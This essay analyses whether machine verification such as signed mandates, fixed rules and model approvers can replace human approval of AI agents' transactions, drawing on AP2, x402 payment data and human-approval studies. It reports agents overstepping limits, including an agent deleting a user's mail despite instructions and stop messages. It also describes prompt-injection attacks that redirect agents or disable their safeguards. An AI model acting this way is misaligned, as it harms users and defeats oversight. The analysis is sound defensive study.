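# Can checks between machines replace human approval of each transaction an AI agent makes?

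## Approval of each transaction, and the argument for removing it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions for someone, using tools such as a payment service, an email account or a web browser. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A transaction is an act by the agent that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message, a deleted file or a signed order. Many systems use per-transaction approval, which holds each transaction until a person approves or rejects it. Other systems, most of them recent, use machine-to-machine verification, which lets a transaction through once another computer system has checked it, without a person. The question is for which transactions, if any, machine-to-machine verification can replace human approval.

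Suppose a person asks an agent to buy her a camera for at most $50. The agent finds a compact camera for $45 and adds it to a basket at an online shop. If each transaction needs her approval, the agent then shows her the camera, the seller, the price and the delivery address, and pays only if she presses a button. Otherwise, the agent pays at once and she learns of the purchase from the receipt.

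Payment systems were built around a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google gave to the industry body FIDO Alliance in April 2026, is designed to work without that click as well. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a mode for each version of the camera purchase. In "Human Present" mode, the user sees the finished order and approves it. In "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of limits beforehand, and the agent completes an order within them. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes this as a change in timing, where a customer may consent in advance and the agent may pay later, when the customer is elsewhere.

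### Three kinds of machine check

A shop that receives an order from the camera buyer's agent could check that the agent has her authority. The usual tool is a digital signature, which uses a pair of matched numbers called keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Software combines the secret key with a document to produce a short string, the signature, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the document. The test fails if someone later changes even one character of the document, and nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the secret key. A hash is a short string that a fixed formula computes from a document of any length. The same document always yields the same hash, and with a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to construct a different document with the same hash. A signed statement can therefore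 identify exactly one order by including that order's hash.

In the example, the buyer might sign a statement that this agent may spend up to $50 on one camera before Friday. A mandate is a signed, machine-readable statement like this one, setting out what an agent may do, within what limits and until when. The party that checks it, such as the shop or a bank, is the verifier. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel says that the retailer and the payment service can verify who issued an authorisation record and whether anyone has changed it. The signature does not show whether the signer read the record carefully.

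Fixed rules are another kind of check. Ordinary code compares the price with 50, looks for the seller on a list and reads the date. A limit that a program can test this way is called a constraint. AP2 requires validation to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same order, even at a company that uses AI for the rest of its work. Rules and signatures are often used together, since the signature shows that the limits are the buyer's own and the code shows that the order falls within them. But a company can cap its agents' spending without signatures, and a mandate with hardly any limits can still have a valid signature.

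No program of this sort can test for "a camera she would be happy with". A dummy security camera at $45 satisfies the price limit. This is why there is interest in having a second AI model, called a model approver, read the buyer's request and the proposed order and judge whether the purchase should go ahead. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber discusses one already in use, the auto mode of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A model approver can detect things that no rule covers. It can also be wrong in ways that a comparison of two numbers cannot, because it is the same sort of system as the agent it checks.

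### Volume, speed and small amounts

The practical pressure to remove human approval comes mostly from very small payments. Harvey, in *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report by the digital-asset firm Keyrock, counted over $73 million in 176 million agent payments. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, gives the period as May 2025 to April 2026. The average payment was about 41 cents, but most were smaller. Harvey puts the median between 1 and 10 cents, with 76% of payments under 30 cents, roughly the fixed fee on a card transaction. At a wage of $20 an hour, ten seconds of a person's attention cost between 5 and 6 cents, so for many of these payments, asking for approval would cost about as much as the purchase itself.

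These payments use x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase built. A program requests data from a web server, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed payment in a dollar-linked digital token. Gazquez Rausch and Sawhney (2026), in *Machine-to-machine (M2M) payments*, an article for the payments company Adyen, describe the kind of case the designers have in mind. A developer gives a coding agent $50 to spend while it builds a feature. The agent runs short of computing power and buys more, then pays a market-data service for each query and another service for each test it runs. The developer set a budget to avoid being consulted at every step. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, says of x402 that "No human approves the payment", and the process has no place for a confirmation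 step or a review queue.

It is unclear how many of these payments come from agents. Coinbase collaborated on the Keyrock report and has an interest in a large number. Other analysts have since examined the same public ledgers, including Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, and Visa with the data firm Artemis. Their totals differ widely. The averages below are value divided by number of payments.

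| Count of x402 payments | Period | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | over $73 million | 41 cents |
| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Ling and colleagues, the Base blockchain only | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Visa, wash and test activity removed | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

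Hodge reports less money than Harvey over a longer period. The more serious problem is that few of the payments reached an outside party. Ling and colleagues sorted every payment on Base by where the money went. In 21.2% of them, the payer and payee were the same wallet or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed inside one cluster of linked accounts. The remaining 15% or so did reach someone outside, but the researchers classify these payments as unattributed rather than genuine. The intermediaries that relay x402 payments also cover the network fees, so a payer can produce millions of payments for almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the whole count would cost about $355,583 in fees.

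Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. Hodge concedes that the tests may miss real agents that use a single service, because they count any payer that always pays the same price as a script.

The headline count is therefore poor evidence that people have handed their spending to agents on any scale. It is better evidence that the transactions are small, since the average in every count is well under a dollar. Approving each transaction looks absurd when purchases of data and computing power are that small, but not when an agent is buying the camera. Visa calls the first kind "micro commerce", in which software pays software, and the second "macro commerce", in which an agent makes consumer-sized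 purchases for a person. A buyer who spends $45 once has time to check the purchase, but she may not be available at the right moment. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that Amazon's shopping assistant can watch a product's price and complete the purchase when the price reaches a set level. That could happen while the customer is asleep.

### How often agents still ask

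Most shopping agents ask for a person's approval before a purchase. Gazquez Rausch and Sawhney, who consulted more than 70 merchants and other companies in the trade, wrote in August 2026 that agentic commerce is still concentrated where an agent prepares a purchase and a person makes it. They add that much of the traffic between machines is testing and hackathons. In February, the lawyer Earp-Thomas (2026) similarly reported in *When AI Clicks "Pay"* that users explicitly approve any payment in the most common arrangement, while a smaller group of systems buys automatically when preset conditions are met. Some of the movement has even been away from automation. According to Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), OpenAI opened a checkout inside its chat product in September 2025, closed it within six months, and now sends shoppers to retailers' own sites to pay.

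None of these sources gives a percentage. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied about a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through the company's public interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, which is a looser condition than approving the particular act. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, a Claude model classified them, and the researchers could not see any later review.

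The study has clearer figures on how often users choose to turn off approval of each action, which Claude Code requires by default. New users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who have run about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the increase as growing trust, but notes that some of it may come from users who never liked the default and eventually changed it.

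### What an approval does

Human approval of a transaction serves at least five distinct purposes at once, which makes it hard to say what removing it would lose.

An approval can confirm who is asking. If the camera buyer has to approve the order with her fingerprint, the shop has some reason to think it comes from her and not from someone who has got into her account. Ordinary online shopping already confirms identity poorly. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that once a customer has logged in, a retailer assumes the customer is responsible for everything done through the account.

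Human approval of a transaction can give consent, and the shop has no claim on the buyer's money until it does. Luitel's example in Fortune shows how consent can be missing even when everyone is correctly identified. A person tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer can show an order from the right account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none of them links the charge to the task.

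Human approval lets the principal check that a transaction matches what they want. People leave a lot out of their instructions. The camera buyer did not say that she wanted a digital one, but she would see immediately that the camera in the basket takes film. CBS News retells the case of Sebastian Heyneman, a company founder who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for a fee of $30,000, which he could not afford. He had authorised the task, but a request to approve the fee would have given him the chance to say that this was not what he wanted.

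Human approval of each transaction can catch an agent's errors, such as a misread price, or a stranger's attempt to mislead it. The startup founder Bretton Auerbach described to CBS News a fraudulent page that says "Paste your credit card number here" in large type. An agent might obey that instruction. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. A buyer who sees an unfamiliar delivery address on the approval screen can stop the order.

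Finally, an approval can settle who is responsible for the result. A buyer who has approved a purchase can hardly claim that she didn't order it. Merchants told Gazquez Rausch and Sawhney that they expect weaker evidence of consent and more "the agent did it" disputes. Visa says that when an agent buys the wrong thing, the blame could fall on the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model or the merchant, and that it isn't obvious which it should be.

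In practice, an approval can do some of these jobs without doing the others. A buyer who presses the button without looking has still shown who she is, consented at least in a thin sense, and left a record that can be used against her. But she has not compared the camera with what she wanted, so she has caught no mistakes, and her approval protects the shop more than it protects her.

### The argument

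The case for dropping the button can now be put in four premises.

1. Per-transaction approval is worth keeping only for the jobs it does.
2. People who have to approve many transactions do those jobs badly.
3. For some transactions, machine checks do the jobs at least as well.
4. For those transactions, what the machine checks miss is limited in size, recoverable, and noticed in time.

Therefore, for those transactions, per-transaction approval may go.

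The conclusion applies only to a class of transactions that might turn out to be small, and a person could accept it while insisting on other kinds of human supervision. It also permits removing approval of each transaction without requiring it. The reason to remove approval is to save human attention, and the amount saved is considerable for a stream of three-cent payments but slight for the purchase of one camera.

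Premise 2 is a claim about human behaviour. The often-quoted figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests does not settle whether it is true, since most of those requests may have deserved approval. The premise also supports the argument less than its defenders tend to suppose. Even if people check badly, machines may not check well, and a poor human check added to a machine check may still be better than the machine check alone. Premise 2 does lower the standard that premise 3 must meet, because machine checks have to be compared with a real person on her fortieth request of the day, not an ideally attentive reader.

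Premise 3 has to hold for each of the five jobs separately, because a good average would not help the buyer if the checks failed at one of them. Fatigue does not affect code that compares 45 with 50, and a signature is harder to fake than a press of a button on an unlocked phone. But checks that are more reliable than the buyer on identity and price could still fail to detect that the camera takes film.

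Premise 4 requires that any loss the checks fail to prevent be small, recoverable and noticed soon. The camera purchase seems to meet all three conditions easily, since the loss is at most $50 provided that the agent can use its authority only once, the shop may take returns, and the buyer will notice when the parcel arrives. Other transactions fail just one condition. A small recurring payment can go unnoticed for a year, and an email to a customer may cost nothing but cannot be unsent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, which suggests that recovery is often possible. However, this figure measures the proportion of actions rather than the amount of harm, and Anthropic warns that a single error among the rare risky actions can matter a great deal.

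### Whether consent matters apart from its results

There is a serious objection to Premise 1, although it looks like the least controversial of the four, since a procedure seems worth keeping only for what it does. Suppose instead that the buyer asks the agent only to look for cameras, and it buys one. The camera is the model she would have picked, the price is the lowest anywhere, and she can return it for a full refund. Nothing bad has come of this, but she still has a complaint, because it was her money and her decision. If approval were only a means of getting good purchases, she would have nothing to complain about.

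Consent is already on the list of jobs, but that does not meet the objection. A machine can take over comparing prices because it does not matter who compares them, whereas it matters very much who consents. If the consent must be hers, no verifier can supply it "at least as well", and premise 3 fails for every transaction.

People seem to care about making the decision themselves, though the evidence mixes this with worry about bad results. Andrew Lee, who founded the agent company Tasklet, told CBS News "I like to control where my money goes myself", and also said that agents are hard to trust. The Paypers reports that in a British survey for the payments company Checkout.com, 48% of respondents worried about losing control over their purchases, while 40% would be comfortable letting an agent handle the ones they find boring. The second figure is some evidence against the view that every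 purchase calls for a fresh decision.

The reply to the objection is that people have long given standing consent to human agents. If someone gives a friend $50 to buy a camera, the friend buys one without calling from the shop to confirm, and nobody thinks the friend has spent the money without permission. Companies let purchasing staff order supplies in the same way. In each case, the person or company paying consented in advance to a range of purchases. Kiplinger compares an AI agent to a person who has been given a credit card, and American law takes a similar view. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that a credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and that a user who gives account credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible to the bank for the resulting transactions.

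This reply seems to me to be right about the principle, though the legal rules lend it less support than they appear to.

The reply is right about the principle, which also explains the complaint in the altered example, where the buyer had consented only to a search. But the legal rules support the reply less than they appear to. Under the rules for electronic transfers from consumer accounts, as Mondaq notes, a transfer is presumed authorised once the consumer has given an agent their credentials, even if the agent then goes beyond what the consumer intended. This rule allocates losses between customers and banks. It can treat a payment as authorised even when the customer never agreed to it in any ordinary sense, so it cannot show that standing consent covered the payment.

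The comparison with a friend also has its limits. A friend knows without being told not to buy a stolen camera, and can be blamed for doing so. Visa says that commerce generally assumes a human buyer who has judgement and whom others can hold responsible. AP2's *Agent Authorization* goes further and holds that even well-behaved agents need tighter limits than human users would, because their processes are non-deterministic, so the same request may lead to different actions on different days. A principal who relies on standing consent must therefore write down much of what she could leave to a friend's common sense. "A camera for at most $50, before Friday" comes reasonably close to doing this. If she writes only "buy whatever I need this month", it is doubtful that she has consented to any particular purchase.

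Standing consent also becomes outdated. Luitel writes in Fortune that an application may hold an access token, a piece of data that gives it access to an account, which the user approved weeks ago. The token still permits a checkout today, even though the user has now asked only for a search. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would define one class of agents as those authorised in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable manner. Standing consent needs roughly these four properties to serve the purpose the reply gives it.

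A buyer may also want to approve purchases simply because she likes choosing her own cameras. Visa reports that people want to know how they will stay in control before they give up much of it. Some of them will not be satisfied by any error rate, however low. No one is obliged to appoint a human agent, and if a shop or an AI agent's provider switches off a buyer's approvals for her, it cannot claim to have her standing consent, because she gave none. Premise 1 should therefore say that approval is worth keeping both for the jobs it does and wherever the principal wants to keep it. The principal must be the one who decides to give it up, for a stated range of transactions, and she must be able to reverse that decision.

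## How well people judge the transactions they are asked to approve

If Premise 2 is right, a principal who has many transactions to approve will judge them poorly. Researchers can test this by mixing bad requests with good ones and counting how many of the bad ones people refuse. In three studies from 2026, people refused between 14% and 76% of the bad requests, so how well they judge depends heavily on the conditions in which they decide.

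### One dangerous command in a session

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To compare human approval with auto mode, in which a model approves Claude Code's requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. The agent asked them for permission to run commands, which can copy, alter or delete files or send data elsewhere. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

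The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode let through.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that adding the poor human check to the better machine check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the total from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). Those six were among the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, but the commands that got past the model were also harder than average for people.

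People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain why testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands early on.

The 13.6% may not apply directly to a person spending her own money, for several reasons. Anthropic sells the product, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were working on an artificial project and had no files of their own to lose. It is also unclear how well they could read the commands, because the announcement's text calls them "professional testers" but its chart caption, as described by the programmer Simon Willison, calls them "paid developers". The transactions were coding commands, which are harder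 to understand than an order for a camera.

Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode stopped during the study. That figure matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Even if people protecting their own files caught three times the share that these testers caught with the vendor's files, they would catch about 41%, compared with auto mode's 89%.

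### Requests that go beyond the task

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied decisions much closer to ordinary shopping. In the study, 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks the participant had set and 7 went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. The assistant might offer to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read the user's recent bank transactions or announce publicly that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in plain language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

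One group approved or refused every action. They refused about 60% of the overreaching actions and approved 94% of the necessary ones. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged for review, including all seven overreaching actions.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to the participant later in the day. The assistant carried out 148 acts of overreach under this system. Participants had approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule.

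Choosing "ask" was understandable for spending, because "never" would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. It was less understandable for private information, because both of the assistant's actions that day were overreach and "never" would not have blocked anything the user wanted. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, though they could not have known in advance what the assistant would try to do. Of the 23 who chose "ask", 15 later let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages.

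The rule-writers approved 66.8% of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every transaction. Part of the difference may come from selection, because people who had written "never" did not see the prompts. But selection cannot account for all of it, because the rule-writers let through more overreach even when the automatic refusals are counted. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan says the experiment cannot identify the cause.

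These approvals also may not have been mistakes. Overreach here means something the user had not asked for, but she may still want it. Someone who decides on the spot that she would like $12 of travel insurance has fully consented to it. Of the 34 people in the first group, 30 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which seems reasonable. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of the overreach.

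Participants' own earlier answers are a better sign of error. Beforehand, they told Yan which example actions an assistant should never take. The rule-writers later received 56 prompts to approve overreaching actions they had ruled out in this way, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the circumstances, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. Yet participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to what a user has approved.

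### What the prompt shows

A person can also approve a bad request because nothing on the screen shows what is wrong with it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so even a careful reader would have no reason to refuse.

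*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to test four versions of an approval prompt. Eighty volunteers, 20 per version, each judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions. The first version gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but it connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one sentence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

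| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, connected and summed up | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first version to the last, mostly because of added information. The last change only rearranged the information, and its effect is statistically uncertain. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both before and after the rearrangement. The samples were small, and Hossain and colleagues call their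 analysis exploratory.

The better prompts also took more work. Volunteers spent about 33 seconds on each decision with the fourth version, about twice as long as with the first, and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. At the $20 an hour used earlier, each decision costs about 18 cents. That is little to pay for checking what an auditor receives, but it is several times the value of a typical payment between machines. Fifty such decisions in a row would take nearly half an hour, while volunteers in the study made at most twelve, plus two for practice.

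### Approval in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. The 93% mentioned earlier is its figure from March, published in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), which describes users who "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and a user who approved 97% would refuse thirty times as many as the perfect reviewer.

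Many users have chosen not to see some or all approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed all approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for some commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests, using 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using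 an agent to save time.

In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If they do, their overall carelessness matters less, because they are saving their attention for the requests that need it. However, the testers in the experiment missed most of a set of commands that should have prompted this scrutiny. People may overestimate how alert they are, or they may recognise danger when a request is labelled as a deletion but miss it in the middle of a long command.

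Public reports of coding agents misusing files give some support to both explanations. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 such reports, including confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet caused harm. They judged that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little, with a few reports in both groups. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

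In most of the 105 reports, then, the problem was that nobody reviewed the request, rather than that someone misjudged it. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of prompts, which can run to hundreds in a session. Their collection cannot show how often approval fails, since people who lose files are more likely to post about it than people who refuse a deletion. It does show that a system that formally requires approval can ask for it so often that users stop reviewing the requests.

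Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who approve by hand may be doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

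### Why the catch rates differ

The experiments differ in how common the bad requests were, how long people had been at it and what they could see.

| Study | Bad requests among those shown | What the person read | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session, sometimes after more than 50 others | A command | 13.6% |
| Yan, every action shown | 7 of 18 | Plain description | 60% |
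| Yan, a model chose what to show | 7 of 10 | Plain description | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest prompt | 6 of 12 | Short description | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 6 of 12 | Facts connected and summed up | 75.8% |

People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when they are looking for both. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and much of the research on it concerns medical and airport screening. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained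 searchers missed 40% or more of targets in some experiments where a tenth or fewer of the images contained one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport security officers among those who show the effect, so training does not remove it.

People miss rare targets even when they are wide awake. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports an experiment in which participants looked for two kinds of target. The total number of targets stayed the same, and people missed more of whichever kind was rarer. This seems to be partly because expectation changes how much evidence people demand. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in this threshold. A baggage screener who has found nothing in the last two hundred bags needs a stronger reason to stop the next one.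 Some searchers also get into the habit of pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too soon. A user who has approved forty harmless commands is in much the same position when judging the next one.

Finding a shape in a picture is different from understanding a command, so these numbers do not carry over to approvals. But a baggage image, like a permission prompt, stays on the screen until the person moves on, and people still miss rare targets when they have all the time they want. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling the searchers how they had done, and this also produced more false alarms.

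Habituation is a different process: people respond less and less to something they have seen many times, whatever it contains. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate without considering them. They expect habituation to become the main danger outside the laboratory, where violations are rarer than the one in two their volunteers faced. In the command experiment, habituation and rarity would have acted together. By the fiftieth request, a tester had seen many similar prompts and learned that none was dangerous. Either effect, or tiredness, could explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

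Rarity is only part of the explanation. Overreaching requests made up 70% of what Yan's second group saw and 39% of what the first group saw, but the second group refused no more of them. When bad requests are already common, making them more common may have little effect. The remaining approvals presumably reflect taste, since some people are happy to buy the lounge pass.

Practice could improve or worsen people's judgment. An experienced programmer can read a command that means nothing to a beginner, but she has also approved thousands of them and may check them less carefully. Stakes probably matter too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that offering a reward for finding rare targets reduces the effect, which suggests that a buyer would be more alert with her own $45 than a tester is with a vendor's imaginary files. No experiment has yet varied rarity, practice, stakes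 and prompt content separately for agents' transactions, so we do not know how much of the gap between 14% and 76% each explains.

### What premise 2 can claim

Claude Code users approve 97% of single requests, but according to Anthropic they reject 39% of plans, which outline the work Claude Code proposes to do. A plan describes the work as a whole, and the user probably has a view about it already. Many people must reject a plan because they would prefer another, so a rejection doesn't always mean the user caught a danger. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will approve whatever an agent shows them.

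An agent's arguments can still sway people who are engaged in a decision. *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, describes an experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an imaginary advice programme for farms. For each of four choices of method, the researchers picked one of two reasonable options at random and told the agent to argue for it. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent's arguments had no influence. Following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable. But the result suggests that a principal who knows only what her agent tells her about a purchase may mistake its preference for her own.

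The studies measure only whether people notice errors, attacks and actions they did not ask for, not how well an approval confirms who is asking, gives consent or settles responsibility.

Premise 2 should therefore claim only that people let through many harmful transactions when they must approve frequent, mostly harmless ones from prompts that do not make the consequences plain. That would closely fit an agent buying data at three cents a query, if its principal were asked to approve each query. It does not fit the camera buyer, who sees one order for something she wanted, with a picture and a price. Poor performance on the first kind of request is no reason to stop asking people about the second. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its advice, which still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

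## How one machine checks another's authority to transact

Machine checks can do the jobs of a human approval, as premise 3 requires, only if the agent cannot bypass them. Many of the limits people give agents are only sentences in the agent's instructions, so the agent can bypass them.

### Limits inside and outside the agent

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, deleted mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, without her approval. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a session to fit what the model can take in at once, and the shortened record left out her instruction to wait.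 Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands to clear out older mail. She could not stop it from her phone. She ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed the processes there, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports.

Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue's condition, like her later messages, was text for the model to read. The mail server had no record of the condition and carried out the deletions because the agent had valid access to her account. If the server, or a program in front of it, had required Yue's separate approval for each deletion, it would have refused the agent's unapproved requests even after the agent lost her condition.

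Yan built a proxy that can enforce such a rule by sitting between an agent and its tools. The proxy sorts each tool by what it can do, such as delete or spend, and looks up the user's rule. It then forwards the agent's request, blocks it or asks the user. If two rules apply, the proxy follows the stricter one, and if none applies, it asks the user. Compaction cannot remove these rules, because they are not part of the session. But the proxy uses an AI model to sort the tools from their names and descriptions. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine it, the model agreed with human annotators about a tool's main action 90% of the time. If the model confidently labelled a deletion tool as harmless, the proxy could apply the wrong rule.

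A limit inside the agent can also fail under attack. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes attacks in which files in a code repository disabled a coding agent's safeguards, which ran in the same process as the agent. In another incident, a malicious message in a public repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent held a single access token that covered every repository the user could reach, so the server treated its requests as authorized.

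AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, and it treats every AI model involved in a purchase as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore assigns the checks to parties other than the agent.

### The roles in AP2

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | Task | May an AI model run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, assembles the order and presents the mandates | Yes, AP2 expects it |
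| Trusted surface | Shows the buyer a mandate and obtains her consent before signing it | No |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, such as a card, for one purchase | Yes |
| Merchant | Offers the goods and completes the order | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Yes |

The trusted surface is a screen run by non-AI code. It could belong to the buyer's bank, her phone's operating system, her browser or the shopping agent's own app. AP2 keeps AI models out of this role because the agent drafts the mandate. If a model also displayed it, a prompt injection could make the screen show $50 while the buyer signed for $500.

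AP2 leaves validation to ordinary code, so a shop may use a model to answer questions or recommend a camera, but not to decide whether the mandate covers the order.

One company can hold several roles, and it can hire a contractor to do its checks. A firm that provides a shopping agent might also run the trusted surface and store the buyer's card. As a result, far fewer than five independent parties might check a purchase.

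### The purchase with the buyer present

Suppose the buyer is holding her phone when the agent finds the $45 camera. The names and numbers are invented, but the steps are those of AP2's human-present mode.

The agent puts one compact camera, product number CAM-2041, into a basket at Larkfield Cameras. Larkfield's server returns a signed checkout, a record of the finished order and its $45 total. Signing it commits the shop to supplying that order.

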